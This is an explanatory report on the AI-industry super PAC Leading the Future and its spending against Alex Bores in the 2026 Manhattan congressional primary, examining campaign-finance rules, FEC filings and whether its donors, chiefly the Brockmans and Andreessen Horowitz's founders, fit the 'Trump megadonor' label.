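# The "Trump megadonor" case against the AI super PAC that opposed Alex Bores

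## The Manhattan primary and the rules on super PAC money

In 2026 Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the state's AI safety law, ran for a seat in Congress from Manhattan and lost the primary. Leading the Future, a political network that AI investors and executives set up to elect candidates friendly to the industry, spent about $8 million trying to defeat him. Critics of the network answered by pointing at its donors. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and Anna Brockman had given heavily both to Leading the Future and to the main group supporting President Donald Trump, so the critics presented the ads against Bores as the work of "Trump megadonors". (A megadonor, a word with no legal definition, is someone who gives $1 million or more to political committees.)

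The charge concerns a chain of payments in which the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future and an affiliate, Think Big, paid for the ads about Bores. How much one can infer about those ads from the donors' other gifts depends partly on how such chains work in American election law and partly on the race in which the ads ran.

### An open seat in a Democratic district

New York's 12th congressional district, or NY-12, runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It has the highest per-capita income in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report from the eve of the vote. Jerry Nadler, a Democrat first elected to the House in 1992, decided not to run again.

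The district leans so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's primary on June 23, 2026 was "all but certain" to win in November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In that primary, an attack linking a rival's backers to Trump would reach an electorate with few Trump supporters.

Eight Democrats ran, and Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* lists four, including Bores, who led in polling, fundraising and local press attention as of April. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) describes Micah Lasher, the eventual winner and also a state Assembly member, as a longtime member of the city's Democratic establishment who ran as the most experienced candidate. Nadler endorsed Lasher in February.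 Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had little political experience. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who had become a fierce critic of Trump, presented his campaign as an effort to impeach the president.

Lasher had also supported Bores's AI law, as The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* points out. This complicates any reading of the race as a vote on AI, since voters who wanted more rules for AI companies could choose Lasher and still get a representative who had backed some.

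### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, who was 35 at the time of the primary, grew up on the Upper East Side and has a master's degree in computer science. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to government agencies and businesses, first as a data scientist and later leading some of its work for the US government. Bores has said he left because Palantir renewed its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. Later press accounts of the departure conflicted, and Bores disputed them. He won a seat in the Assembly in 2022, took office in January 2023 and entered the race for Congress in October 2025.

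By then Bores was known mainly for the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which he had championed with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, published while the bill awaited the governor's signature, reported that the bill as passed prohibited companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. Bores said he had consulted OpenAI and its rival Anthropic during the drafting and had dropped a requirement for outside safety audits because the industry would not accept it.

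Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a weaker bill. She proposed replacing the entire text with the wording of a California law, and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the amendment containing the negotiated changes on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

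The final law covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must register with the state and publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, defined as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over $1 billion in property damage. All frontier developers must publish reports about their models and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public will not see those incident reports, because the law exempts them from the state's public records rules. The state attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison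 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the earlier figures were $10 million and $30 million.

When Leading the Future began opposing Bores in November 2025, the stronger bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision. By the time Manhattan voted, the law mostly required disclosure from companies. But Bores was running for Congress, which could go much further. He wanted it to adopt more safety rules for AI development, chatbots and data centres, as NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reported in January.

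### Leading the Future picks a target

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. In its launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to support candidates of either party who shared its agenda and oppose those who did not. It also said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. It listed New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first four states. The backers it named included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, Bores's former employer.

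Two political consultants from opposite parties run the network. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Republicans. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Vlasto was also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which was the model for the network. Fairshake had helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a sceptic of cryptocurrency, in 2024, and had spent $10 million against Katie Porter in a California Senate primary that she lost (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). Its record made it fairly clear that another industry could also get politicians' attention by spending heavily against a few of them.

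The network says it wants a single national standard for AI. In November 2025 it began a $10 million campaign urging Congress to override what it calls a patchwork of state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). A spokesperson later told The New Republic that it was "flat wrong" to claim the group opposes regulation. That is open to some doubt, at least for the backers. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a proposal earlier in 2025 to stop states from passing AI rules for ten years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and Congress had no national standard ready to replace state rules. The Senate dropped the proposal.

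On November 17, 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto named Bores as their first target. In a statement quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), they accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's edge in AI. Bores wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026) that he had received a call with the news the day before, while getting ready to celebrate a wedding anniversary.

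Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" at that point, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, so he was an odd target if the aim was only to keep a likely winner out of the House. Targeting him makes more sense as a warning. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of such spending, on both sides of the issue, was to send a message to other candidates. White was inferring the motive as an outsider, though the Fairshake precedent makes her view more plausible.

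### From a cheque to a television ad

Suppose Ruth Ames, an invented retired executive in Ohio, has $1 million to spend on keeping a certain candidate out of Congress. She could give to a rival's campaign, but federal law caps that gift at $3,500 per election in 2025 and 2026. The primary and the general election count separately, so she could give one candidate at most $7,000, as PolicyRisk, a policy reference site, explains.

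Ames writes her cheque to a super PAC instead. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees and spend without limit on elections, but it may not give money to candidates. Foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks may not contribute, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law.

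A donor can legally give $1 million to a super PAC but not $10,000 to a candidate because of a series of court rulings. *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), a report by Congress's research service, describes them. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit independent expenditures, meaning money that someone spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The Court reasoned that an ad made without the candidate's involvement is less useful to the candidate and less likely to be part of a corrupt bargain. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it gave companies and unions the same freedom to spend. A federal appeals court then held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending does not corrupt, the government has no anticorruption reason to limit gifts to a group that only spends independently.

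Ames's super PAC can give money to other super PACs instead of buying the ad itself. A national group, for example, might pass $3 million from several donors to an affiliate that works on House races. The affiliate's report to the FEC then lists the national group as the source of the money, so a reporter has to look through the donors in the national group's report to find Ames. Because the national group pools its donors' money, the reports can show that Ames helped pay for everything the group did, but not that her money, rather than another donor's, bought a particular ad.

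The ban on coordination applies when the affiliate hires people to make the ad. *Coordinated communications* sets out the FEC's three-part test, which covers who paid for the ad, what the ad contains, and what dealings the payer had with a campaign or party. If an ad meets all three parts, it counts as a contribution to the campaign, which a super PAC may not make. The affiliate would break the ban if it ran the attack at the request of a rival candidate, or if that candidate's staff helped decide when it should air. It may use anything the rival has published, including speeches, press releases and the campaign website, so a campaign can make its wishes known by posting them.

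When a super PAC runs an attack ad, the campaign it is barred from working with is usually that of a rival of the candidate it attacks. Think Big, which opposed Bores, could not plan its ads with Lasher's campaign or any other in the race, and the super PACs that supported Bores could not plan theirs with him. Candidates do not control super PAC money and cannot lawfully direct it, whether it supports or opposes them.

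Campaign Legal Center, a group that argues for stricter rules, contends in *PACs, Super PACs and More* that illegal coordination is common in both parties and that the FEC has never fined a super PAC for working closely with a candidate. The FEC has also loosened the ban on coordination, though it still covers television ads. One decision lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing, according to the same group's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025).

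The disclaimer on Ames's ad names the affiliate, which paid for it, but not Ames herself. Until the 20th day before an election, a committee must publicly report independent expenditures within 48 hours once they reach $10,000, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures* (2009). After that, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. This change came in early June for the Manhattan primary.

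Donors' names take longer to become public because they appear in a committee's regular reports, which come out monthly or quarterly during an election year. If Ames had sent her cheque in the last two weeks before the June 23 primary, the public would have learned of the ad within a day or so, but not of her gift until July, after the vote.

If Ames wants nobody to learn of her donation, she can give to a nonprofit, typically one that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such a group may accept unlimited gifts, generally need not name its donors publicly, and may pass money on to a super PAC. The super PAC's report then names the nonprofit but not Ames. Money given this way is called dark money. The main restraint is that election work may not be the nonprofit's primary purpose, which many read as a limit of just under half its spending, according to Campaign Legal Center.

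Both sides of the fight over Bores used super PACs and nonprofits. Leading the Future combines super PACs with nonprofits, including Build American AI, which does its public advocacy. Its main opponent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and funds the Jobs and Democracy PAC, the largest outside spender for Bores. Voters could find out more about the super PACs' donors than about the nonprofits'. The Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future are on record because a super PAC has to list its donors. The public knows that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action because Anthropic chose to announce it, and The New Republic found the group's other funders "less clear".

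## Who gave the money, and how much of it reached the race

In September 2025 Greg and Anna Brockman gave $50 million to two super PACs. Each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future and $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. The "Trump megadonor" charge is based on these four gifts. FEC filings show what share of each committee's money came from these gifts, who else gave, and how much of the money was spent on ads about Bores.

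### Separate gifts to separate committees

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million in receipts for the committee's first four and a half months, through the end of 2025. About half came from the Brockmans' gifts on September 12. Andreessen Horowitz had given $25 million three weeks earlier. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest.

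MAGA Inc. drew on many more donors. It raised about $102 million between July 1 and December 22, 2025, according to Singh's (2026) Reuters report, *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*. The Brockmans' $25 million was about a quarter of that total.

Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, found that the Brockmans had no history of political giving near this scale. Greg Brockman's largest earlier donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site relaying a Wired report. In that report, Brockman described the new gifts as a matter of AI policy rather than party.

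Think Big paid for the ads against Bores. The gift to MAGA Inc. was separate and did not fund them. Nearly all of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future and one investor, Ron Conway, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), part of a tracker of AI money in elections. Leading the Future's donors were the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and Perplexity. MAGA Inc. is not listed as a donor to either group. By early February 2026 it had spent only $1.7 million on elections, all for a Republican in a Tennessee special election, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026).

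The filings support the claim that the Brockmans were among the largest funders of both Trump's super PAC and the AI super PAC that opposed Bores. It would be wrong to go further and say that Trump's super PAC attacked Bores, or that money the Brockmans gave to support Trump was spent on the Manhattan race.

### Was Brockman Trump's largest donor?

A stronger version of the charge is that Greg Brockman is Trump's largest donor. This is true of donations to MAGA Inc. in the second half of 2025 if Brockman and his wife are counted as one donor. Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) lists $25 million from Brockman, $20 million from Foris DAX, which operates the Crypto.com exchange, and $11 million from the third-largest donor, the investor Konstantin Sokolov.

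Bloomberg and Reuters both credit the whole $25 million to Greg Brockman, although Anna Brockman gave half of it. If the Brockmans are counted separately, Foris DAX was the largest donor even in those six months. Counting them together seems reasonable, since they made identical gifts to the same committees in the same month.

Over a longer period, the claim fails either way. Foris DAX gave $10 million in February 2025, according to the Brennan Center, and had given $30 million by the end of the year. In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, written for the watchdog group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) calculated that the total had reached $35 million, including filings from the first quarter of 2026. The Brockmans had given $25 million, as had Diane Hendricks, a billionaire who gives to conservative causes. The pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren,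 had also given a combined $25 million.

MAGA Inc. raised $305 million between the 2024 election and early 2026, and the Brockmans gave about 8 percent of it. Their share shrank because the committee raised another $111.6 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to its filing (MAGA Inc., 2026).

No ranking of this kind covers all of Trump's donors. The Brennan Center notes that Securing American Greatness, a pro-Trump nonprofit that does not name its donors, passed more than $21 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025. Private donors are also paying for a new White House ballroom that Trump has priced at $400 million, and no full list of them is public. It is safest to describe the Brockmans as among the largest known donors to Trump's main super PAC in this period.

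### The second $25 million

The Information described the Brockmans as giving Leading the Future $50 million, while most other outlets reported $25 million. The figures differ because Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in total, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and some accounts treated that pledge as a completed gift.

The second half did not arrive. Stan (2026) summarises the New York Times reporting in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In February the super PAC told the Times that the money would come in the first quarter of 2026, but it did not come in that quarter or the next. In June Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that the couple had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

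Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker by Molly White, also lists no gift from either Brockman after September 12, 2025. They gave $25 million of the $50 million they pledged.

The Times did not publish Brockman's message until September 30, three months after the primary. During the campaign, critics who used the $50 million figure were repeating what the super PAC had said.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave another $25 million as planned on February 11, 2026, which brought the total donated to Leading the Future to $75.1 million. The Brockmans had supplied half of the money in 2025, but their share had fallen to a third by the time Manhattan voted.

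### Why the announced totals were larger

In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash, NOTUS (2026) reported. But the filings showed that the main super PAC had raised $50.3 million and that the network's super PACs together had $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). After the first quarter the network increased its announced total to more than $140 million, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported. By then the main super PAC had received about $75.5 million, including interest.

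The network's nonprofits probably account for part of the difference, because the announced totals include them and the super PACs' filings do not. One of them, Build American AI, received $500,000 from Leading the Future in 2025. (NOTUS reports $5 million, but the filing shows $500,000.) Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* notes that it is unknown whether AI executives or companies also gave directly to Build American AI.

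Unpaid pledges may explain more of the gap between the $125 million announcement and the filings. Andreessen and Horowitz together pledged $50 million, as did the Brockmans, and each pair had paid half by the end of 2025. The unpaid $50 million would cover about two thirds of the gap.

The later announcement gives this some support. The announced total rose by about $15 million between January and April, but Leading the Future alone received $25 million in that time, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. If the January figure had included only money already received, the total should have risen by at least $25 million. The network seems to have counted some of the new money in advance. No filing breaks down the announced totals, so this is an inference. If it is right, the $125 million and the $140 million may both include the $25 million that the Brockmans never paid.

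A second figure of $125 million comes from a complaint to the FEC, in which Campaign Legal Center (2026) stated that a handful of investors had put more than that amount into the network. The total includes $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, but these are the same $50 million. When a partnership gives to a super PAC, the filing lists the payment once and then attributes it to the partners, as Leading the Future's report does with the first $25 million. Counting this money only once brings the total to $75.1 million.

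Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million for the whole network seems to contain a smaller error of the same kind, because it includes $5 million that Leading the Future passed to Think Big. Without that transfer, publicly traceable donations to the network's super PACs came to about $75.9 million.

### Which donors the label fits

The table sets out what each named backer is known to have given.

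| Donor | To the Leading the Future network | To Trump's side | To Democrats | Does "Trump megadonor" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million to Leading the Future | $25 million to MAGA Inc. | $5,400 to Clinton in 2016 (Greg) | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million to Leading the Future, as half of the firm's $50 million | $3 million to MAGA Inc.; part of a joint $7 million in 2024 | Indirectly, through crypto super PACs that backed both parties | Yes |
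| Ben Horowitz | $25 million to Leading the Future, as the other half | Part of the same $7 million | Indirectly, as with Andreessen | Yes |
| Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 to American Mission | $1 million to America PAC in 2024 | None known | Barely |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 to Think Big | None known | Backed Kamala Harris in 2024 | No |
| Perplexity | $100,000 to Leading the Future | Not known | Not known | Not on this evidence |

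Critics focused on the Brockmans, but Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future twice as much. They gave less to Trump's side. In the 2024 election they gave $7 million to the pro-Trump group Right for America, Massoglia reports, and Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* says each gave millions. Andreessen also gave $3 million to MAGA Inc., according to BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site. Trump later appointed him to a council of science advisers.

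Andreessen and Horowitz both put far more into cryptocurrency politics than into Trump's election. They gave $70 million to Fairshake and similar super PACs in the 2024 cycle. The industry's money helped two Democrats and a Republican win Senate seats in that cycle. "Trump megadonor" is accurate for both men, but it describes a fairly small part of their political spending.

*OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) lists Palantir co-founder Lonsdale, along with Brockman and Andreessen, as a major Trump donor who funded Leading the Future. Lonsdale did give $1 million to America PAC, the group Elon Musk set up to support Trump in 2024, which just meets the usual threshold for a megadonor. But the only money connected to him in the network's filings is $250,000 that a company called Lonsdale Enterprises gave to American Mission,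 the affiliate that supports Republicans. Unless Lonsdale also gave through a nonprofit, none of his money paid for ads against Bores.

Conway, a veteran Silicon Valley investor and Democratic donor, is the clearest exception to the "Trump megadonor" label, having supported Harris against Trump in 2024. On October 21, 2025, Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, the committee that attacked Bores, and is the only individual on record as giving it a large sum directly. The Brockmans' money reached Think Big only through Leading the Future. But Conway gave almost four weeks before the network named Bores as its first target, and Think Big later supported sixteen other Democrats, so the gift is weak evidence that Conway wanted Bores to lose.

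For Perplexity, the gift to Leading the Future is too small to make the company a megadonor of any kind.

People who had each given at least $1 million to Trump's side supplied nearly all of the $75.9 million in traceable donations, so "Trump megadonors" is close to accurate as a description of where the money came from. The label does not fit Conway or Perplexity, but they gave $600,000 between them, less than 1 percent of the total.

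This does not mean that the network worked for Trump. By Citation Needed's count, it had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats by November 2026. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* cites an NBC News report that the White House was displeased that the AI industry was giving to a group that helped Democrats at all.

### How much reached Manhattan

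Leading the Future leaves buying election ads to its affiliates. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) records transfers of $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission on December 15, 2025, and again on February 24, 2026. By mid-October, Think Big had received a total of $24.5 million from Leading the Future.

Spending against Bores started small and accelerated after early May. City & State (2026) reported in January that Think Big had spent nearly $120,000 on its first attack ad and another $326,000 on a second, about Bores's work at Palantir. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put the total at $1.22 million in mid-February, and Campaign Legal Center's complaint put it at just over $2.4 million in early May. The total was $4.17 million on June 4, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, and Think Big reported $6.47 million six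 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Reported total against Bores |
|---|---|
| January | about $0.45 million |
| February 14 | $1.22 million |
| Early May | over $2.4 million |
| June 4 | $4.17 million |
| June 10 | $6.47 million |
| June 17 | $7.6 million |
| Final total | $8.16 million |

Almost half of the spending was reported after June 4, in the last three weeks before the vote. Bores had been campaigning on a larger number. He told the Associated Press that the race had begun with "AI megadonors pledging $10 million to stop me". That figure is accurate for the pledge, but the network spent about $1.8 million less, according to Think Big's reports.

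Bores was still by far the network's largest target. The $8.16 million it spent against him was 22 percent of its spending on federal races by November 2026. The next largest sum, $5.2 million, went to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. All the money the network spent opposing candidates went against Bores. A rival network, also funded by AI money, supported him, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in FEC records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for and against him.

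Leading the Future pooled its donors' money, so one can only estimate the Brockmans' part of the $8.16 million by dividing the cost in proportion to what each donor gave. On that basis, the Brockmans paid for about $2.7 million of the ads against Bores, Andreessen and Horowitz for about $5.3 million, and Conway for about $160,000. This split is an accounting convention, but it suggests the Brockmans' share was probably about a tenth of what they gave to MAGA Inc.

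The money is harder to trace after it leaves Think Big. By the end of April the committee had spent about $6.7 million across all its races and paid 96.8 percent of it to one company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC, according to Campaign Legal Center. Think Big's reports from February and June list payments to Lantern for digital and television advertising against Bores. Lantern was formed on October 30, 2025, has no website and uses a mail centre in Nevada as its address. American Mission paid most of its money to a similar company formed on the same day.

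Campaign Legal Center alleges that these companies are shells the super PACs used to hide which firms did the work, breaking the rule that committees must disclose whom they pay. If this is correct, voters could still learn that the Brockmans had helped pay for the ads, but not who had made them.

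## What commentators argued from the donations

In mid-May 2026, Eliza Orlins compared the Brockmans' two $25 million gifts in her Substack newsletter, *Objection*. Orlins is a public defender in Manhattan who ran for district attorney in 2021. The newsletter directory Reletter lists *Objection* as having hundreds of paid subscribers, so her post is more useful as an example of the argument than as a measure of its reach.

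Most of the post concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's parents are suing OpenAI. Orlins goes through their complaint and presents the RAISE Act as the remedy. She then writes that Greg Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, from "the same wallet". She says the donors are behind the ads because they "are afraid of accountability when their products kill people". She does not claim that the ads serve Trump or that he had any part in them. She covers the MAGA Inc. gift in only a few short sentences, from which Democratic readers learn what sort of person is paying for the ads.

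The post is weakest on the law. Orlins writes that, under the RAISE Act, the public would find out when a chatbot helps a child plan a suicide. But the act is mainly about large catastrophes, and it keeps companies' incident reports out of the public record. She also says Leading the Future's stated mission is to defeat candidates who support AI regulation, leaving out its promise to support candidates who share its agenda.

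Other critics filled in reasoning that Orlins left to the reader. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

- The people who fund Trump also pay for the ads against Bores.
- Those people want something from the government.
- The ads therefore serve Trump's agenda, or the donors' business, or both.
- Democratic voters should therefore discount the ads.

Few critics made all four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

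### Who the critics named

The filings support the first claim for the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz, who supplied nearly all of the network's traceable money. Critics made errors mainly when they named additional funders. An opinion piece in Common Dreams described the funders as "Trump-aligned billionaire executives" at OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, named the three companies themselves as the funders in its headline. Of the three, only Andreessen Horowitz appears in the filings as a donor.

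Palantir was on these lists because of Joe Lonsdale, whose company gave $250,000 to American Mission, the network's Republican arm. The connection appealed to critics because Think Big was attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir. When City & State asked Josh Vlasto about it, he replied that Lonsdale's money had gone to American Mission, not Think Big. Anthony Maio's newsletter post *The Shell Game*, from the same month as Orlins's, calls that answer "technically true, and politically meaningless" because the same people run both committees.

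Maio has a point, because money that Lonsdale gives to one affiliate leaves more of the common pool for the other. But the sum is about a third of 1 percent of what the network's super PACs are known to have raised, so the ads would almost certainly have run without it.

Maio also dates the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. to September 2024, a year too early. In September 2024, a gift of that size would have been an attempt to get Trump elected. By September 2025, Trump was already president and could not run again, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* points out. The correct date makes it somewhat more likely that the Brockmans wanted good relations with the government, and somewhat less likely that they wanted Trump to win an election.

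### The dispute over "OpenAI-backed"

Many critics extended their criticism from Greg Brockman to OpenAI, the company he helps run. Leading the Future had encouraged this. On the eve of the primary, Kelsey Piper (2026) recalled in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the PAC's launch press release said it represented "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators".

OpenAI responded by distinguishing its president's donations from its own. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), a June 1 statement, the company wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. No filing contradicts this. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it.

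The claim about distance is harder to accept. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had earlier helped create Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry network on which this one was modeled. According to Maio, the Wall Street Journal's report on the launch said Lehane took part in the early conversations, along with Brockman and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, published in June, said Lehane had advised on setting up the super PACs and Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. People in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead the group, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane gave advice at the start and has no current role.

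Transformer also obtained a May 3 text message in which Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, wrote that four entities funded the project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Asked later who did what, Leamer said that the "corporate funders all have a say" but that he dealt directly with Vlasto and Zac Moffatt. A spokesperson for Leading the Future said that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given money to Build American AI.

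Leamer may have been using the company's name to mean its president, as many reporters did. This is hard to check because Build American AI does not have to name its donors. Even on that reading, Leamer was describing funders with some influence over the network, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that two consultants decide everything.

Critics also pointed to the policy positions that OpenAI and Leading the Future shared. Maio writes that when the news outlet Punchbowl asked Lehane to name an issue on which the two disagreed, he could not. The Tech Oversight Project called them "two sides of the same coin" because both opposed the strongest AI safety laws. This shows that the two wanted much the same thing, but not that one controlled the other, since two organisations with a shared interest in light regulation would probably agree on most things anyway.

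Some OpenAI staff wanted no association with the group. Employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with it at a May meeting that Transformer describes as tense. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the June statement and said "personally I really dislike a lot of things I’ve heard about LTF". Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff. Lehane had already told one outlet that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics", a narrower complaint than disagreeing with the group's aims.

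Other people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two more candidates who favour AI regulation, according to Inc. (2026), which cites Transformer's analysis of federal records. If donations from people at OpenAI are enough to make a group "OpenAI-backed", then the label also applies to Bores's campaign, where it would be unhelpful. The case for calling Leading the Future "OpenAI-backed" has to rest on the rank of Brockman, the company's president, and Lehane, its head of policy, who were both involved at the beginning.

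According to the public record, OpenAI's policy chief helped set up the group, and OpenAI's president and Anna Brockman gave it a third of its money. Calling the group "OpenAI-funded" is wrong on that evidence. "OpenAI-backed" is vague enough to be defensible, but readers will probably think it means the company paid.

### What the donors wanted from the government

The second claim is the least controversial, because the donors had openly said that they wanted something. The network's main demand was preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted that this position "mirrors President Trump's".

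When the gift to MAGA Inc. became public, The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that OpenAI stood to benefit from the looser rules Trump had promised, and that large donors like Brockman might be hoping for access or influence. That motive remains possible, but no published document shows the Brockmans asking the administration for anything in return.

The Brockmans' donation in September 2025 cannot explain Trump's policy on state AI laws, because Republicans in Congress were already trying to block those laws in July. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove their ten-year ban on such laws from a larger bill. The timing looks suggestive at first because Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, after the donation. The New Republic reported that the order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws it considered "onerous".

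There is better evidence of influence from another donor, Andreessen Horowitz. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, published days before Trump signed the order, reported that a leaked draft of it drew directly on a memo the firm had released in September. The memo argued that the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states, prevents states from regulating AI companies. This suggests that on this issue the White House was adopting the industry's policy, which is nearly the reverse of donors carrying out Trump's wishes.

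Campaign Legal Center made a broader version of this case after the primary. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published on September 29, 2026, says that AI companies and executives first gave heavily to Trump's incoming administration, starting in late 2024, and saw what the report calls "returns" in the form of influence over policy. They then turned to Congress and the midterms. On this account, the gifts to Trump and the ads in Manhattan were separate means to the same end.

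Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to the Brennan Center. These gifts were much smaller than the Brockmans' $25 million, but they make it risky to treat a gift to Trump as a sign of personal loyalty, since companies with business before the government were giving routinely.

Brockman has explained the donations differently. In a February 2026 WIRED interview quoted by Gizmodo, he presented himself as someone outside party politics who wanted AI to "benefit everyone". He said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. Asked about two people whom federal agents had killed in Minnesota in January, he did not comment directly but said AI was "a uniting technology". Gizmodo dismissed that as public relations.

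Maio puts more weight on another line from the interview, in which Brockman said the mission "transcends companies and corporate frameworks". Maio argues that because this is OpenAI's founding mission, the donations cannot also be personal. That doesn't seem to follow, since someone can believe in an employer's stated purpose and spend their own money on it. Brockman's words also separate the mission from the company at least as much as they connect the two.

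Brockman's account does not contradict the critics' second claim. He says the money was meant to win support for AI. The critics agree, and add that this support is also worth a great deal to him as president of OpenAI. He may well be sincere about the mission, but he would still have a financial interest.

### Trump's agenda or the industry's

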